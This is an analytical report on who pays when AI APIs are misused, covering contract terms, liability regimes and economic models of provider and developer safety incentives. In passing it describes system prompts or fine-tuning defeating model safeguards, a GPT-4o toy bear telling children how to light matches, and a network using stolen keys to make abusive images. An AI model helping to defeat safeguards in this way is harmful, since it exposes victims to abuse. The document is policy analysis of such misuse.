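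The Hawley–Murphy bill would not help the victims, because making a fake nude is not hacking. It would apply if the firm also ran an agent that broke into women's accounts to steal photographs. The firm would then be liable as an operator that knew what its agent would do, and the provider would be liable if it had no reasonable safeguards against such attacks.

Under the AI LEAD Act, the victims could sue the provider for defective design if the bill's definition of harm covered their losses, which were mainly emotional. They would have a good argument if a few sentences in the system prompt had defeated the safeguards. The firm should also remain liable because it misused the model deliberately.

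The victims could recover the most under the Future of Life Institute's bill. Rewriting a system prompt doesn't change the model, so the provider of an advanced model would still count as its manufacturer. If the court found the model defective and imposed joint and several liability, the victims could collect the full €2 million from the provider.

A safe harbour would leave the victims with €200,000 if the provider had met the standard. If the protection ended when the employee read the complaint, the provider could again owe the later €800,000, which would bring the victims' total back to €1 million.

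## What do API contracts change?

An API contract can determine whether the model provider or the developer ultimately pays for the developer's misuse, and it gives the provider the right to end the developer's access. It can't take away the victim's claim, release either company from a regulator's rules or make a firm with no money pay. Providers write the standard terms, and small developers normally accept them with a click, so the terms mostly favour the provider.

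### What the terms forbid

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Stability AI all forbid sexual images of people who have not consented. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban "non-consensual intimate content". Anthropic also bans tools designed to produce such images, so a developer who builds one breaks the rule before anyone uses it. *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, an entry in ConductAtlas' archive of companies' terms, dates that policy to 12 November 2026.

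The companies disagree more about lawful sexual content. Anthropic bans all sexually explicit material, including "erotic chats". The 31 July 2025 version of Stability AI's *Acceptable Use Policy*, which the company replaced on 30 September 2026, banned content relating to sexual acts. OpenAI's list has no such general ban for adults. A lawful companion app for adults may therefore breach one supplier's contract but not another's.

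The contracts also differ on children. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), in force since 23 March, forbid developers from using the API in any app likely to attract users under 18. OpenAI and Anthropic allow products for minors but attach extra rules.

### Who answers for the end users

OpenAI's Services Agreement of 1 May 2025 made the developer responsible for everything that happens under its account, including what end users do through its app. The developer also promised not to "permit" end users to break the law or OpenAI's policies. A new version took effect on 1 January 2026, and OpenAI kept both clauses in the edition for US government buyers, which the government approved on 30 April. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms* dates to 17 June 2025, also make the customer responsible for "all activity under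 its account". Google's terms make developers responsible for their own use of generated content and for its use by anyone they share it with. Stability AI's 2025 policy binds everyone who uses the models but doesn't expressly require developers to police end users.

The terms are vaguer about what a developer must do. Anthropic requires developers to disclose that customer-facing chatbots are AI, and Google leaves developers to choose suitable safety settings. A developer could follow such rules and still lack the complaints channel that the Guangzhou court expected of the Ultraman website.

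A clause that makes the customer responsible for all activity under its account, read literally, covers what a thief does with a stolen key. That is hard on the customer, but someone has to pay for the thief's usage, and only the customer could have kept the key secret. It is less clear that the customer must also cover a victim's lawsuit against the provider. Anthropic's indemnity covers use by the customer or its "Users", meaning the customer's own customers and end users, and a thief is arguably neither. OpenAI's 2025 indemnity covered any use of the services that broke the agreement, without specifying who had to be using them.

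### Who covers whose losses

Model providers and developers make promises to each other, but those promises cover different risks. Providers mainly promise to protect developers from intellectual property claims. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, OpenAI covers an API customer if someone alleges that the model's output infringes their rights. This protection doesn't apply if the customer or its end users should have known the output was likely to infringe, or ignored OpenAI's safety features. Anthropic's promise has similar exceptions.

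Those exceptions would have mattered to the Ultraman website. If its supplier had offered OpenAI's terms, it could probably have refused to pay, because a user who types "Ultraman" should expect to get Ultraman. The promise is more useful to a developer whose app reproduces a protected picture that nobody asked for. It does very little for a developer whose app produces a fake nude, because the victim's main complaint is about her privacy and dignity rather than copyright.

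Developers promise more in return. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement required customers to cover any third party's claim related to their app, apparently even if they had followed every rule. Anthropic's customers cover claims related to data that they or their end users submit, or to any use that breaks its policies. ConductAtlas quotes a clause in which Stability AI's users agree to "indemnify, defend, and hold" the company harmless. Google's Gemini terms contain no indemnity of their own, but developers must also accept Google's general API terms.

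Some buyers get better terms. OpenAI's agreement for US government customers omits the customer's indemnity because federal agencies generally cannot promise to pay an unlimited future sum. Small developers are not under that restriction and have little bargaining power.

Anthropic and OpenAI also cap damages. Under Anthropic's terms, neither side owes the other more than the previous twelve months' fees, and neither can claim lost profits. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* describes the same twelve-month limit in OpenAI's current agreement. A developer that pays €3,000 a month could recover at most €36,000 if Anthropic broke the contract. But Anthropic's cap does not apply to indemnities, so the same developer could owe Anthropic millions over a victim's lawsuit. Anthropic's intellectual property indemnity for developers is uncapped too.

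### A €2 million promise from a firm with €200,000

Suppose a court orders the model provider to pay the victims of the five-person firm's app their full €2 million. The firm broke the usage policy on purpose, so the provider claims the €2 million back under the indemnity. But the firm has only €200,000, so the provider recovers at most that and loses at least €1.8 million. It recovers less if other creditors get to the firm's money first.

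Even without a contract, the provider could claim €1.5 million from the firm if the provider were a quarter to blame. The indemnity raises that claim to €2 million, but the provider would collect nothing extra because the firm can't pay even the smaller sum. If the customer were a large bank, the provider could collect the whole €2 million, and the indemnity would save it €500,000.

The provider might not be entitled to the full amount anyway. Anthropic's indemnities do not apply to the extent that the allegation arises from the protected company's own "violations of law". If the victims won because the provider had ignored a complaint, the firm could argue that this carelessness was such a violation. The provider would answer that the phrase means breaking a statute. California law governs most of Anthropic's contracts outside Europe, and courts there have generally been reluctant to let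 a company use a broadly worded indemnity to recover the cost of its own active negligence. The firm's argument therefore seems fairly good for the losses that followed the complaint.

Another clause lets the company paying the indemnity control the defence, including the choice of lawyers. In theory, the founders of an illegal image app could control the provider's defence in a €2 million lawsuit. A sensible provider would pay for its own lawyers and give up the indemnity.

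### Strangers and regulators

A woman depicted in a fake image made through the API never accepted its terms, so the damages cap in those terms does not limit her claim and the arbitration clause does not stop her from suing in court.

A woman depicted in a fake nude normally can't enforce the API contract's ban on such images, even if the ban seems meant to protect her, because courts usually let an outsider sue on a contract only if the parties intended to give her that right. The ban may still be useful to her as evidence, because a provider that has forbidden fake nudes in writing cannot easily claim that it never foresaw anyone making them.

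Two companies cannot agree that the AI Act does not apply to them. A provider that owes the AI Office documentation still owes it after a customer promises to handle all compliance. If the provider is fined for not supplying it, an indemnity may not cover the fine. Anthropic's indemnity covers court judgments in favour of third parties and approved settlements, which do not obviously include a regulator's penalty. Contract wording occasionally changes a regulatory duty, but only where the law allows it, as Article 25 does for suppliers that rule out high-risk uses.

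### Cutting off the customer

The right to suspend the customer is probably the most useful part of the contract for victims. Anthropic may suspend access as soon as it "reasonably believes" that a customer or one of its users is breaking the usage policy, and it owes nothing for the business the customer loses. Suspension doesn't require the 30 days' notice needed to end the contract for a breach. Under its 2025 agreement, OpenAI could ask the developer to remove an offending end user, remove the user itself if the developer was slow, or suspend the developer. So a provider with terms like these can't argue in court that it had to keep serving an abusive app because the customer had paid.

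In the hypothetical case, closing the account at the first complaint would prevent €800,000 of further losses, four times the maximum the indemnity could bring in.

The right to suspend access is weaker in two situations. OpenAI's government edition allows suspension only if the law requires it or there is a security emergency, so breaking the usage policy is not enough by itself. The right is also weaker for downloaded models. Stability AI's policy applies to people who run its models on their own computers, but the penalty is losing access to the company's products and services, which may matter little to someone who already has a copy.

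### A teddy bear and a stolen key

In November 2025 the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group, published tests of AI toys. One of the toys, FoloToy's teddy bear Kumma, ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It told the testers where to find knives and how to light matches, and it discussed sexual practices in detail. OpenAI then suspended FoloToy for violating its policies. FoloToy took its products off sale for a safety review and resumed selling the bear about a week later. The technology news site Futurism reported that owners could now choose OpenAI's newer GPT-5.1 models.

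The contract let OpenAI act without going to court, but OpenAI acted after outsiders had bought the toy, talked to it and published what they found. A filter that judges one reply at a time may not flag an explanation of how to light a match, because it is harmless for an adult. The instructions given to the model for a talking teddy bear would probably have shown that the listener was a child. The quick return suggests that a suspension may not keep a developer away from a provider's models for long, whether the developer gets its account back or buys access through another company.

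Microsoft, by contrast, found the Storm-2139 network itself, starting from one customer's stolen key. It could cancel the stolen keys, but the network could steal more, so Microsoft sued in December 2024. The court let it seize a website central to the operation, and in February 2025 Microsoft named four alleged developers of the tools, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Terms of use were of little help against people abroad who had never been customers, so Microsoft had to rely on computer-crime law and a court order.

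### How well do providers enforce their rules?

Two well-known cases are little evidence of how much misuse goes unnoticed, and the providers have published little that would help estimate it. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) looked at ten leading developers in 2023. All ten published their rules, but only three disclosed how they enforced them, and only two gave users any justification when enforcing them. Those figures are three years old, and OpenAI now offers an appeal, while Anthropic lists the steps it may take, from a warning to termination. Neither policy gives the number of API customers suspended or the share of abuse that the company catches.

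According to the changelog of its usage policies, OpenAI once required developers to submit their apps for review. In October 2022 it let them launch without waiting for approval, and two weeks later it stopped requiring them to register apps at all, relying instead on automated and manual monitoring. The change was probably unavoidable with so many customers, but it means that an abusive app can run until something draws attention to it. AlienChat, for example, ran on foreign models until the police arrested its developers.

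Monitoring also varies between customers. Google's *Abuse monitoring* describes automated scans of Gemini API traffic, followed by a manual check if a project keeps looking suspicious. But Google Cloud's *Abuse monitoring*, in a 2025 version, exempted customers who pay by invoice from the logging of prompts for this purpose, and let others apply to opt out. Invoiced customers tend to be large companies that Google already knows, so the exemption is a reasonable way to focus limited attention, though this approach would not catch a careless app inside a respectable company.

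### Is it safer not to look?

A provider's lawyers might worry that monitoring creates evidence that the provider knew about misuse, which no one could show if it had never looked. The Chinese duty to act on illegal use and American claims for aiding a wrongdoer both depend on what the provider knew, and a warning that an employee had read could prove that knowledge.

Online services in the United States faced this problem in the 1990s, when moderating content could increase their liability for it. In 1991 a federal court in New York held that the online service CompuServe was not liable for a defamatory newsletter it had not reviewed. Four years later a state court treated its rival Prodigy as a publisher, partly because Prodigy moderated its message boards. Congress passed Section 230 partly to remove this disincentive to moderate, but the law does not help model providers if its immunity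 does not cover what their models generate.

Still, deliberate ignorance is a poor defence. In Global-Tech v. SEB (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court held that a company counts as knowing a fact if it believes the fact is very probably true and deliberately avoids confirming it. A provider that switched off a filter because it kept flagging one profitable customer would probably meet that test, while a provider that had never built the filter might not.

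Many claims, including negligence claims and claims under European product liability law, also don't depend on actual knowledge. OpenAI states publicly, "We monitor and enforce policies", and Google says it logs paid customers' prompts for a limited time to detect violations. It would be awkward for either company to argue in court that it couldn't be expected to look for violations.

The riskiest course for a provider is to monitor for misuse and then do nothing about it. Suppose the provider's filter flags the five-person firm's app when the victims have lost €300,000. If an employee reads the warning and closes the account, the victims avoid the remaining €1.7 million in losses. If the employee reads it and leaves the account open, the provider could owe that €1.7 million. If the provider had never monitored, it might have learned of the abuse only from the first complaint, when losses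 had reached €1.2 million. If it closed the account then, it would owe nothing under a rule that requires actual knowledge, but the victims would have lost €900,000 more than if it had acted on the filter's warning.

Under such a rule, a provider that doesn't check for misuse is as safe from liability as one that checks and acts, and it spends less. If the court instead asks what the provider should have known, it could decide that a careful company would have caught the app at €300,000 and make the provider pay the €900,000.

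## Which allocation makes the model provider invest in safety?

A model provider has the strongest financial reason to invest in safety if it must pay for harm that better safeguards would have prevented. Making the provider liable matters most when the downstream developer is too poor to pay. The EU's new product liability rules come closest to creating that incentive, although they exclude many of the losses that generated images cause. Chinese law mainly gives a provider a reason to respond to complaints, and American law is still too uncertain to give it a steady incentive.

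### A firm with little to lose

Suppose the five-person firm from the invented case is careless rather than malicious, and its app has a 1% chance of causing the €2 million in losses. The expected loss to society is €20,000. The firm owns only €200,000, so it can expect to pay at most 1% of that, or €2,000.

A better filter would cost €5,000 and halve the risk, saving society €10,000 on average. That makes it worth buying for society, but the firm would save only €1,000, so it is better off without the filter.

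Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that the problem also makes people too willing to start risky activities. If the app would earn €10,000, the firm would launch it despite an expected €20,000 of harm to other people.

The problem is less severe under negligence than under strict liability, because a firm that buys the filter owes nothing even if harm follows, if the court considers the filter reasonable care. Under strict liability, the filter only reduces the chance that the firm has to pay. Under negligence, the firm would therefore buy the filter once it had more than €500,000 to lose, because its expected loss from the 1% risk would then exceed €5,000. Under strict liability, it would need to have more than €1 million to lose. With €200,000, it wouldn't buy the filter under either rule.

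Insurance could help, but a poor firm has little reason to buy it. A fair premium for €2 million of cover would be €20,000, and nine-tenths of that would pay for losses the firm would never bear itself. If insurance were compulsory, the firm would have to pay for the full risk of its app and might decide not to launch it.

Whether compulsory insurance would also make the firm more careful depends on what the insurer can check. If the insurer halved the premium for firms with the filter, the firm would spend €5,000 on the filter and save €10,000 on the premium. If the insurer couldn't tell which firms had the filter, the firm would have no reason to buy it, and might take even less care than before because its own €200,000 would no longer be at risk. An insurer could probably verify that an app has a login page and a moderation tool. System prompts would be harder to check because a developer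 can rewrite them right after the inspection.

A law could instead require developers to hold a minimum level of assets. Shavell (2005) notes that asset and insurance requirements also help victims collect what a court awards them. But a €2 million minimum would exclude most start-ups, including those willing to pay for the €20,000 of harm their app is expected to cause.

### Making the supplier pay too

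Another remedy is extended liability, which makes a second party liable for harm that the first cannot pay for. According to Shavell, this reduces risk to the extent that the second party has assets at stake and can control what the first one does. A model provider usually has far more money than a small developer, and it can filter requests or close the developer's account. It can also spread the cost of a safeguard over many customers. If 1,000 small firms each bought the €5,000 filter, they would spend €5 million in total. If a provider could build an equally good filter into its API for €1 million, the same protection would cost a fifth as much.

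The provider's incentive depends on how much of the loss it has to cover. Suppose a court would assign the provider a quarter of the responsibility, and the filter halves the 1% risk without affecting whether the provider is liable. Under several liability, the provider would owe €500,000, so the filter would save it an average of €2,500, less than the €5,000 the filter costs. Under joint and several liability, it could owe the full €2 million and recover at most €200,000 from the firm. The filter would then save it about €9,000 on average, which is more than the filter costs.

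*Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2024) analyses a platform that charges businesses for each interaction and can look for harmful businesses and block them. Hua and Spier had social networks and online shops in mind, but an API provider also charges by use and can close accounts. They conclude that the platform's liability is unnecessary if the businesses can pay for all the harm they cause. If the businesses can't, liability gives the platform a reason to raise its price or spend more on checking businesses.

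In an invented example of how their model works, an honest app gains €5 from each request, with a 1% chance of causing €100 of harm. An abusive app gains €8 from each request but has a 10% chance of causing the same harm, so each request leaves society €2 worse off on average. Each app's maker can pay only €10 if harm occurs.

The provider can charge at most €4.90 a request without losing the honest apps. At that price the abusive app still makes a profit of €2.10, so a higher price would drive out the honest apps first. The provider therefore has to find and block the abusive apps. Without liability it has no reason to do so, because it earns €4.90 from each of their requests.

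If the provider must pay the €90 that the app's maker cannot, each abusive request costs it an average of €9 in damages, for a net loss of €4.10. That is more than the €2 that society loses, so the provider would spend too much on checks. In the model, the provider should instead pay €69, which makes its net loss per abusive request €2, the same as society's.

The reduction from €90 to €69 comes from counting the abusive app's profit as a benefit to society. This is reasonable for a product that is merely risky but makes little sense for an app that sells fake nudes. Without that profit, the provider should pay the full €90.

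Extending liability to the provider can also make the developer less careful. *Should Platforms be Held Liable for Defective Third-Party Goods?* (Zennyo, 2023) finds that sellers invest less in safety when the platform takes on some of their liability. Joint and several liability should reduce this problem because the developer remains liable alongside the provider. But a provider that fears large claims may turn away lawful customers.

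### When the provider cannot pay either

An abusive app that causes €2 million in losses won't bankrupt a large model provider, but a catastrophe could. The provider would then be judgment-proof too, so more liability may not make it more careful.

Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model might cause $200 billion in damage. The developer can spend $10 million on safety to bring the risk down to 1%, $50 million to bring it to 0.5%, or $200 million to bring it to 0.1%. He argues that negligence liability gives the developer a significant incentive to choose the more expensive plans, because careful developers can escape liability.

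His figures support this for the $50 million plan but not for the $200 million one. Under strict liability, the developer chooses the cheapest plan, which costs it $60 million, including the expected loss from a 1% chance of losing its $5 billion. The $50 million plan would cost it $75 million on the same basis. Under negligence, the developer chooses the $50 million plan if a court would accept it as reasonable care, because it then costs only $50 million. If the court would require the $200 million plan, the developer does better with the cheapest plan, at $60 million. Yet the $200 million plan is best for society, because it cuts the expected damage by a further $800 million for an extra $150 million.

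Ramakrishnan also warns that a company facing ruinous damages may take greater risks in the hope of earning enough to survive. He concludes that catastrophic risks need regulation before anyone is harmed. That seems right, but it doesn't justify exempting the provider from damages for ordinary misuse, which it can afford to pay.

### How a safety rule can make a product less safe

A model provider may also do less because the law requires its customers to do more. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, which has since appeared in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, show how this can happen. In their model, the provider moves first and gives its model a safety level β₀. The developer then builds a product and can raise the safety level to β₁. In the simplest version, their payoffs are:

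Model provider: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

Developer: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

Here r is the revenue from each unit of final safety, and δ is the provider's share of that revenue. c₀ and c₁ set how expensive safety is for the provider and the developer, respectively. Costs grow with the square of the effort, so each further unit of safety costs more than the last. The developer pays only for the safety it adds.

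This example applies the paper's equations to illustrative values of r = 1, δ = 0.5 and c₀ = c₁ = 0.25. Without regulation, the developer adds safety until another bit would cost more than it earns, which happens at (1 − δ)r ÷ 2c₁ = 1 unit, whatever the provider has done. The provider likewise supplies δr ÷ 2c₀ = 1 unit. Final safety is therefore 2, and each company's payoff is (0.5 × 2) − (0.25 × 1²) = 0.75.

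Now suppose a regulator requires the developer's product to reach a safety level of at least 1.6, which is below its current level of 2. The provider can now invest nothing and rely on the developer to reach 1.6 alone, so final safety falls from 2 to 1.6. The provider's payoff rises to 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.80. The developer's falls to (0.5 × 1.6) − (0.25 × 1.6²) = 0.16, which is still better than leaving the market.

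The results for other rules are:

| Minimum safety level | Provider's safety | Final safety | Provider's payoff | Developer's payoff |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1.6 for the developer | 0 | 1.6 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 2.2 for the developer | 0.10 | 2.2 | 1.10 | 0 |
| 1.1 for the provider | 1.1 | 2.1 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 1.1 for the provider, 2.2 for the developer | 1.1 | 2.2 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

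A strict rule for the developer alone makes the product safer, but the developer does nearly all the work and earns nothing from it. With a rule for each company, the product is just as safe and both companies are better off than with no rule.

The provider and the developer could not achieve this by promising each other to do more. If the provider supplied 1.1 units, the developer would earn slightly more by adding 1.0 than by adding the 1.1 it had promised. The provider foresees this, so it supplies only 1.0. Binding rules for both companies solve the problem because each can rely on the other to comply.

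Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever costs follow this pattern and both companies receive some of the revenue, some weak rule that applies only to the developer will reduce safety. A weak rule requires no more safety than the companies would have achieved without it. Letting the companies renegotiate their shares of the revenue does not remove the problem. In a version of the analysis where companies also invest in performance, they simulated 49,686 combinations of rules and revenue shares and found rules that backfired under each of three ways of bargaining.

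### How well does the model fit API misuse?

The paper models minimum safety standards, not liability. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer writes that the paper does not measure any existing law or show whether liability, audits or taxes would work best. In the model, a developer that stays in the market always meets the standard. Under liability, however, a judgment-proof developer (one with too few assets to pay a court judgment) can ignore the threat of damages. If the provider relied on that developer's liability, the safety work might not get done.

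The model also assumes that customers pay more for a safer product. Hospitals and banks probably do, but the customers of an app that makes fake nudes want fewer safeguards. Even ordinary buyers may not pay more for safety. Arbel (2026) notes in *Catalytic Regulation* that Ford offered seat belts for $9 in 1956 and gained no competitive advantage. Henry Ford II reportedly complained, "McNamara is selling safety, but Chevrolet is selling cars." If safety brings in no revenue, neither company invests in it without a rule, so there is no voluntary investment for a weak rule to reduce.

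A more serious problem is that real developers can remove safety with a system prompt or by fine-tuning, while the developer in the theoretical model can only add it. The result therefore applies better to careless developers than to those who deliberately misuse a foundation model.

The proofs also cover only one provider and one developer. A real provider sells the same model to thousands of developers, and it might lose other customers if it cut safety spending because one group faced a new rule. It could more easily cut work that only the regulated group needs, such as testing the model on medical questions.

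Still, a legislature that makes developers responsible for safety should consider what safety work the model provider will stop doing. Laufer compares placing duties only on developers to requiring restaurants to inspect all their ingredients while imposing no duties on their suppliers.

### Does liability discourage testing?

Testing a model, like monitoring customers, can create evidence that a victim later uses against the company. Ramakrishnan argues that this discourages AI developers from investigating risks and disclosing what they find. Test results might help a victim prove that the model caused her injury. They might also show that the company knew about the danger and released the model anyway, which can lead to punitive damages on top of compensation. He finds this especially worrying in AI because society relies so heavily on developers to discover what could go wrong.

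VandeHei and Allen (2026) write in *Behind the Curtain* that "[c]andor is good for safety but terrible for litigation." They expect companies' lawyers to push for less candour.

But testing can also help a company in court by showing a jury that it was careful. VandeHei and Allen expect AI companies to argue that their public warnings show care too. Lawsuits also make information public, such as the allegations in Raine v. OpenAI about shortened safety testing. Ramakrishnan cites research on the car industry that found private lawsuits had helped start recalls.

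Strict liability would solve only part of the problem. A victim could win without proving carelessness, but evidence of it could still increase her damages. The provider would also lose one reason to test, because proof that it had been careful would no longer be a defence.

Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could penalize companies for staying ignorant of the harm they cause. A company might owe extra damages if it had not tried to discover the harm, disclosed it or hired independent investigators. After a catastrophe, its directors might be personally liable for failing to hire them. He doubts that these measures would be enough, and wants regulators or independent experts to have the power to check a company's testing before anyone is hurt.

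California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act already require developers of the most advanced models to disclose their precautions against certain kinds of dangerous misuse. The duty to report serious incidents under Article 55 of the EU's AI Act serves a similar purpose. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* warns that the scope of this duty is uncertain and recommends stronger incentives for voluntary reports.

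The disclosure problem is probably worst for rare, poorly understood dangers, because a company that doesn't look for them may never have to explain why. It is less serious for fake nudes because everyone in the industry knows that image models can make them, so a jury would probably consider it careless not to test for them.

### What companies and insurers have done

There is little direct evidence that liability for customers' misuse changes how much model providers spend on safety. The companies do regard liability as a business risk. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned in September 2026 that liability for autonomous AI was still an open legal question. Companies that sell shares to the public have to describe such risks to investors, so a warning like this doesn't show that the company has spent more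 on safety.

Insurers have become more cautious. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many American insurers, has offered them optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. An exclusion could give a wealthy model provider more reason to be careful, because more of its own money is at stake. If the developer is small, the main effect is that a victim has no insurer to claim from. Widespread exclusions would also make compulsory insurance hard to introduce, since developers could not buy the cover the law required.

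OpenAI and Character.AI changed their products after being sued. OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025, the month after the Raine family sued. Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters that November, while Megan Garcia's suit and several others were pending. The timing suggests that the lawsuits mattered, but journalists, regulators and legislators were also pressing the companies. Both companies ran the chatbots themselves, so their responses may not show how a provider would react to liability for a downstream developer's misuse. When a downstream developer was involved, OpenAI suspended the maker of the Kumma teddy bear without any lawsuit from a victim.

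Model providers already filter requests and monitor customers even where their liability is unclear, evidently for other reasons, such as their reputation and the demands of large customers. Hua and Spier's economic model probably exaggerates how much this checking depends on the law, because in it a platform without liability does no checking if its business customers are poor enough.

### China's incentives

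China partly solves the problem of judgment-proof developers with prison sentences. Shavell lists criminal penalties among the remedies for people who have too little money to fear a lawsuit, though he notes that they burden society. After the AlienChat and Yuyao sentences, anyone who builds an app to produce obscene material risks prison as well as the firm's assets. The sentences give a careless developer less reason to buy a filter, because both courts relied on evidence of deliberate conduct.

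The model provider could owe €800,000 if it ignores the first complaint, which is almost certainly far more than the firm pays in API fees, so it has good reason to close the account. But the provider would probably not have to pay for losses before that complaint, so a filter that prevented them would save it little or no money.

The Hangzhou ruling on the Ultraman add-ons improves this incentive somewhat. If courts also hold API providers liable for what they should have known, providers will have a reason to look for obvious abuse before anyone complains.

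China's filing system also imposes duties on both companies, as the most successful rules in Laufer's model do. But because it focuses on services that can influence public opinion, officials may pay more attention to political content than to fake nudes, and the system may not cover a provider that sells only to businesses. It is therefore better at making providers respond to known abuse than at making them invest in preventing it.

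### The EU's incentives

The EU's new product liability rules give the provider a reason to improve its model before anyone complains. In the German version of the case, a provider whose safeguards fail against a short system prompt could owe €800,000 for psychological injuries. If the chance of harm is 1%, the provider's expected cost is €8,000.

If the €5,000 filter would make the model safe enough that a court would no longer call it defective, the filter would save the provider the full €8,000 and be worth buying. If a court would still call the model defective, the filter would only halve the risk, saving €4,000, and the provider would not buy it. Courts could therefore encourage investment by making clear which safeguards are good enough.

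Two features of the rules weaken this incentive. Product liability does not cover damage to reputation or privacy, so victims have to prove fault to recover the other €1.2 million. And if courts apply the component defence whenever the developer wrote the system prompt, the provider may owe nothing, however weak its filter was. Courts should reject that reading, because it would give the provider little reason under product liability law to prevent the easiest kinds of misuse.

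The AI Act's ban on sexual-image tools could be a stronger incentive than damages. If the ban covers image APIs, a provider with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €700 million, so even a one-in-a-thousand chance of the maximum fine would have an expected cost of €700,000. But the national authorities that supervise most apps have barely started work, and a provider may reasonably expect them to begin with companies that openly sell undressing tools.

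The AI Act's other duties are split less evenly between provider and developer, because providers of models without systemic risk mainly have to supply documentation. When a company builds a recruitment tool on such a model, the high-risk rules that apply from December 2027 will resemble the rule in Laufer's model that binds only the developer, and the provider could leave more of the safety work to its customer. This would reduce safety only if the rules required less than the companies would have achieved without them.

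Presuming a defect when a company withholds evidence partly addresses the disclosure problem, because it makes hiding test results risky. The presumption does not help when the company never ran the test. Article 55 requires testing only for models with systemic risk.

### America's incentives

An American provider may face large damages but doesn't know whether it will have to pay them. In the California version of the case, a provider might be liable for €950,000 if it owed the victims a duty of care and its safeguards were careless. At a 1% chance of harm, its expected liability is €9,500, which would justify buying a €5,000 filter that satisfied the court. If the provider thinks there is only a 20% chance that a court would find such a duty, its expected liability falls to €1,900 and the filter is no longer worth buying. The provider would have to put the chance of a court finding a duty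 above about 53% for the filter to be worth its price.

Punitive damages, legal costs and bad publicity could change that calculation. Ramakrishnan cites several studies which found that reputational harm from lawsuits deters companies more than financial losses do. A negligence suit is particularly likely to produce such publicity, because the victim has to investigate how the company made its decisions. Bad publicity threatens a well-known provider much more than one that few people have heard of.

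If American courts reject a general duty of care and hold providers liable only for knowingly helping a customer, providers will have much the same incentive as they do under Chinese law. American law would be worse in one respect, because a provider's records of what it knew could also expose it to punitive damages.

The White House's proposed shield, in its broad form, would remove most of the provider's remaining liability under state law. The provider would then expect to pay roughly nothing for the firm's misuse, and the firm would still expect to pay €2,000, so liability law would give neither a financial reason to spend €5,000 to prevent €10,000 of harm. The AI LEAD Act would encourage more investment because it would make the provider pay for a defective design. It would work best if courts tested how easily a developer can defeat the safeguards, since the provider can measure that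 before it sells access.

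## Does liability change who can use the API?

A model provider that fears paying for its customers' misuse can build better safeguards or stop serving the customers it worries about, which is often cheaper. Providers already check identities, reserve some capabilities for vetted customers and refuse to sell to companies from certain countries. When they explain these restrictions, they mostly cite misuse, national security and compliance, and don't mention lawsuits from victims. The best evidence that lawsuits can make a supplier stop selling comes from medical implants in the 1990s.

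### Checking who the customer is

Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) reports that OpenAI began verifying organisations in April 2025 before giving them access to its advanced models through the API. Under the current rules, set out in OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, a business may have to supply its registration number, official documents and a description of how it intends to use OpenAI's services. An individual needs a physical government ID, may have to take a selfie, and can verify only one account or organisation. OpenAI doesn't give its reasons for these requirements in that document.

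Identity checks mainly stop banned users from returning. If OpenAI closes the account of someone who runs a fake-nude app, that person needs more than a new email address to regain access to the restricted models. The checks also give the police a name. They do little to prevent a first offence, because the founders of the five-person firm have real passports and a real company. They also wouldn't have stopped Storm-2139, which used the keys of genuine customers.

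The burden of identity verification falls mostly on developers who work alone or have unusual identity documents. In *Organization verification “Identity rejected” after successful verification flow (solo developer)*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer reports completing every step, being rejected without a second attempt, and being unable to use GPT-5 through the API. Another developer, in *Requesting Staff Assistance*, blames their verification problem on a mismatch between a Taiwanese ID in Chinese and an account in English. We can't tell from two complaints how common these problems are, but OpenAI confirms that nobody can manually override a result.

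Anthropic asks some users for ID as well. Forrester's *Anthropic's Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* quotes Anthropic's reasons as "routine platform integrity checks, or other safety and compliance measures". Anthropic says an outside company, Persona, holds the documents and selfies. That may not reassure developers who don't want to hand over a passport at all.

### Reserving capabilities for vetted customers

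A provider can also sell to everyone but reserve the most dangerous functions for a few users. OpenAI launched a pilot of this kind for computer security on 5 February 2026, described in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). Intent is hard to judge in this field because a request to "find vulnerabilities in my code" could come from a programmer fixing a product or from somebody planning to break into it. OpenAI acknowledged that earlier restrictions had hindered honest work, and it wanted to reduce that friction for defenders while still blocking malicious activity.

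PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that OpenAI later added more tiers for people willing to prove that they defend computer systems. Individuals go through a government ID check and know-your-customer screening like that used by banks, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Since 1 October, they have also needed a paid plan and a hardware security key, according to OpenAI's help pages.

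On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released a single model in two versions, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of security defenders and infrastructure companies. Fable has filters that pass requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, while Mythos has some of those filters lifted. Anthropic said it did this because people could misuse the unfiltered model to cause serious damage. The arrangement continues with the latest version of Mythos, which only vetted security and life-science customers can use, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

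For a downstream developer, the most important rules are in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, as revised in October 2026. Approval covers only work on the developer's own systems. To serve customers, the developer needs separate approval for each service or product, and must explain what each one does and who uses it. Anthropic accepts applications for services in which the developer's own staff operate the model, and for defensive products whose users can't direct the model or see its raw output. It doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model, such as an open-ended security chatbot.

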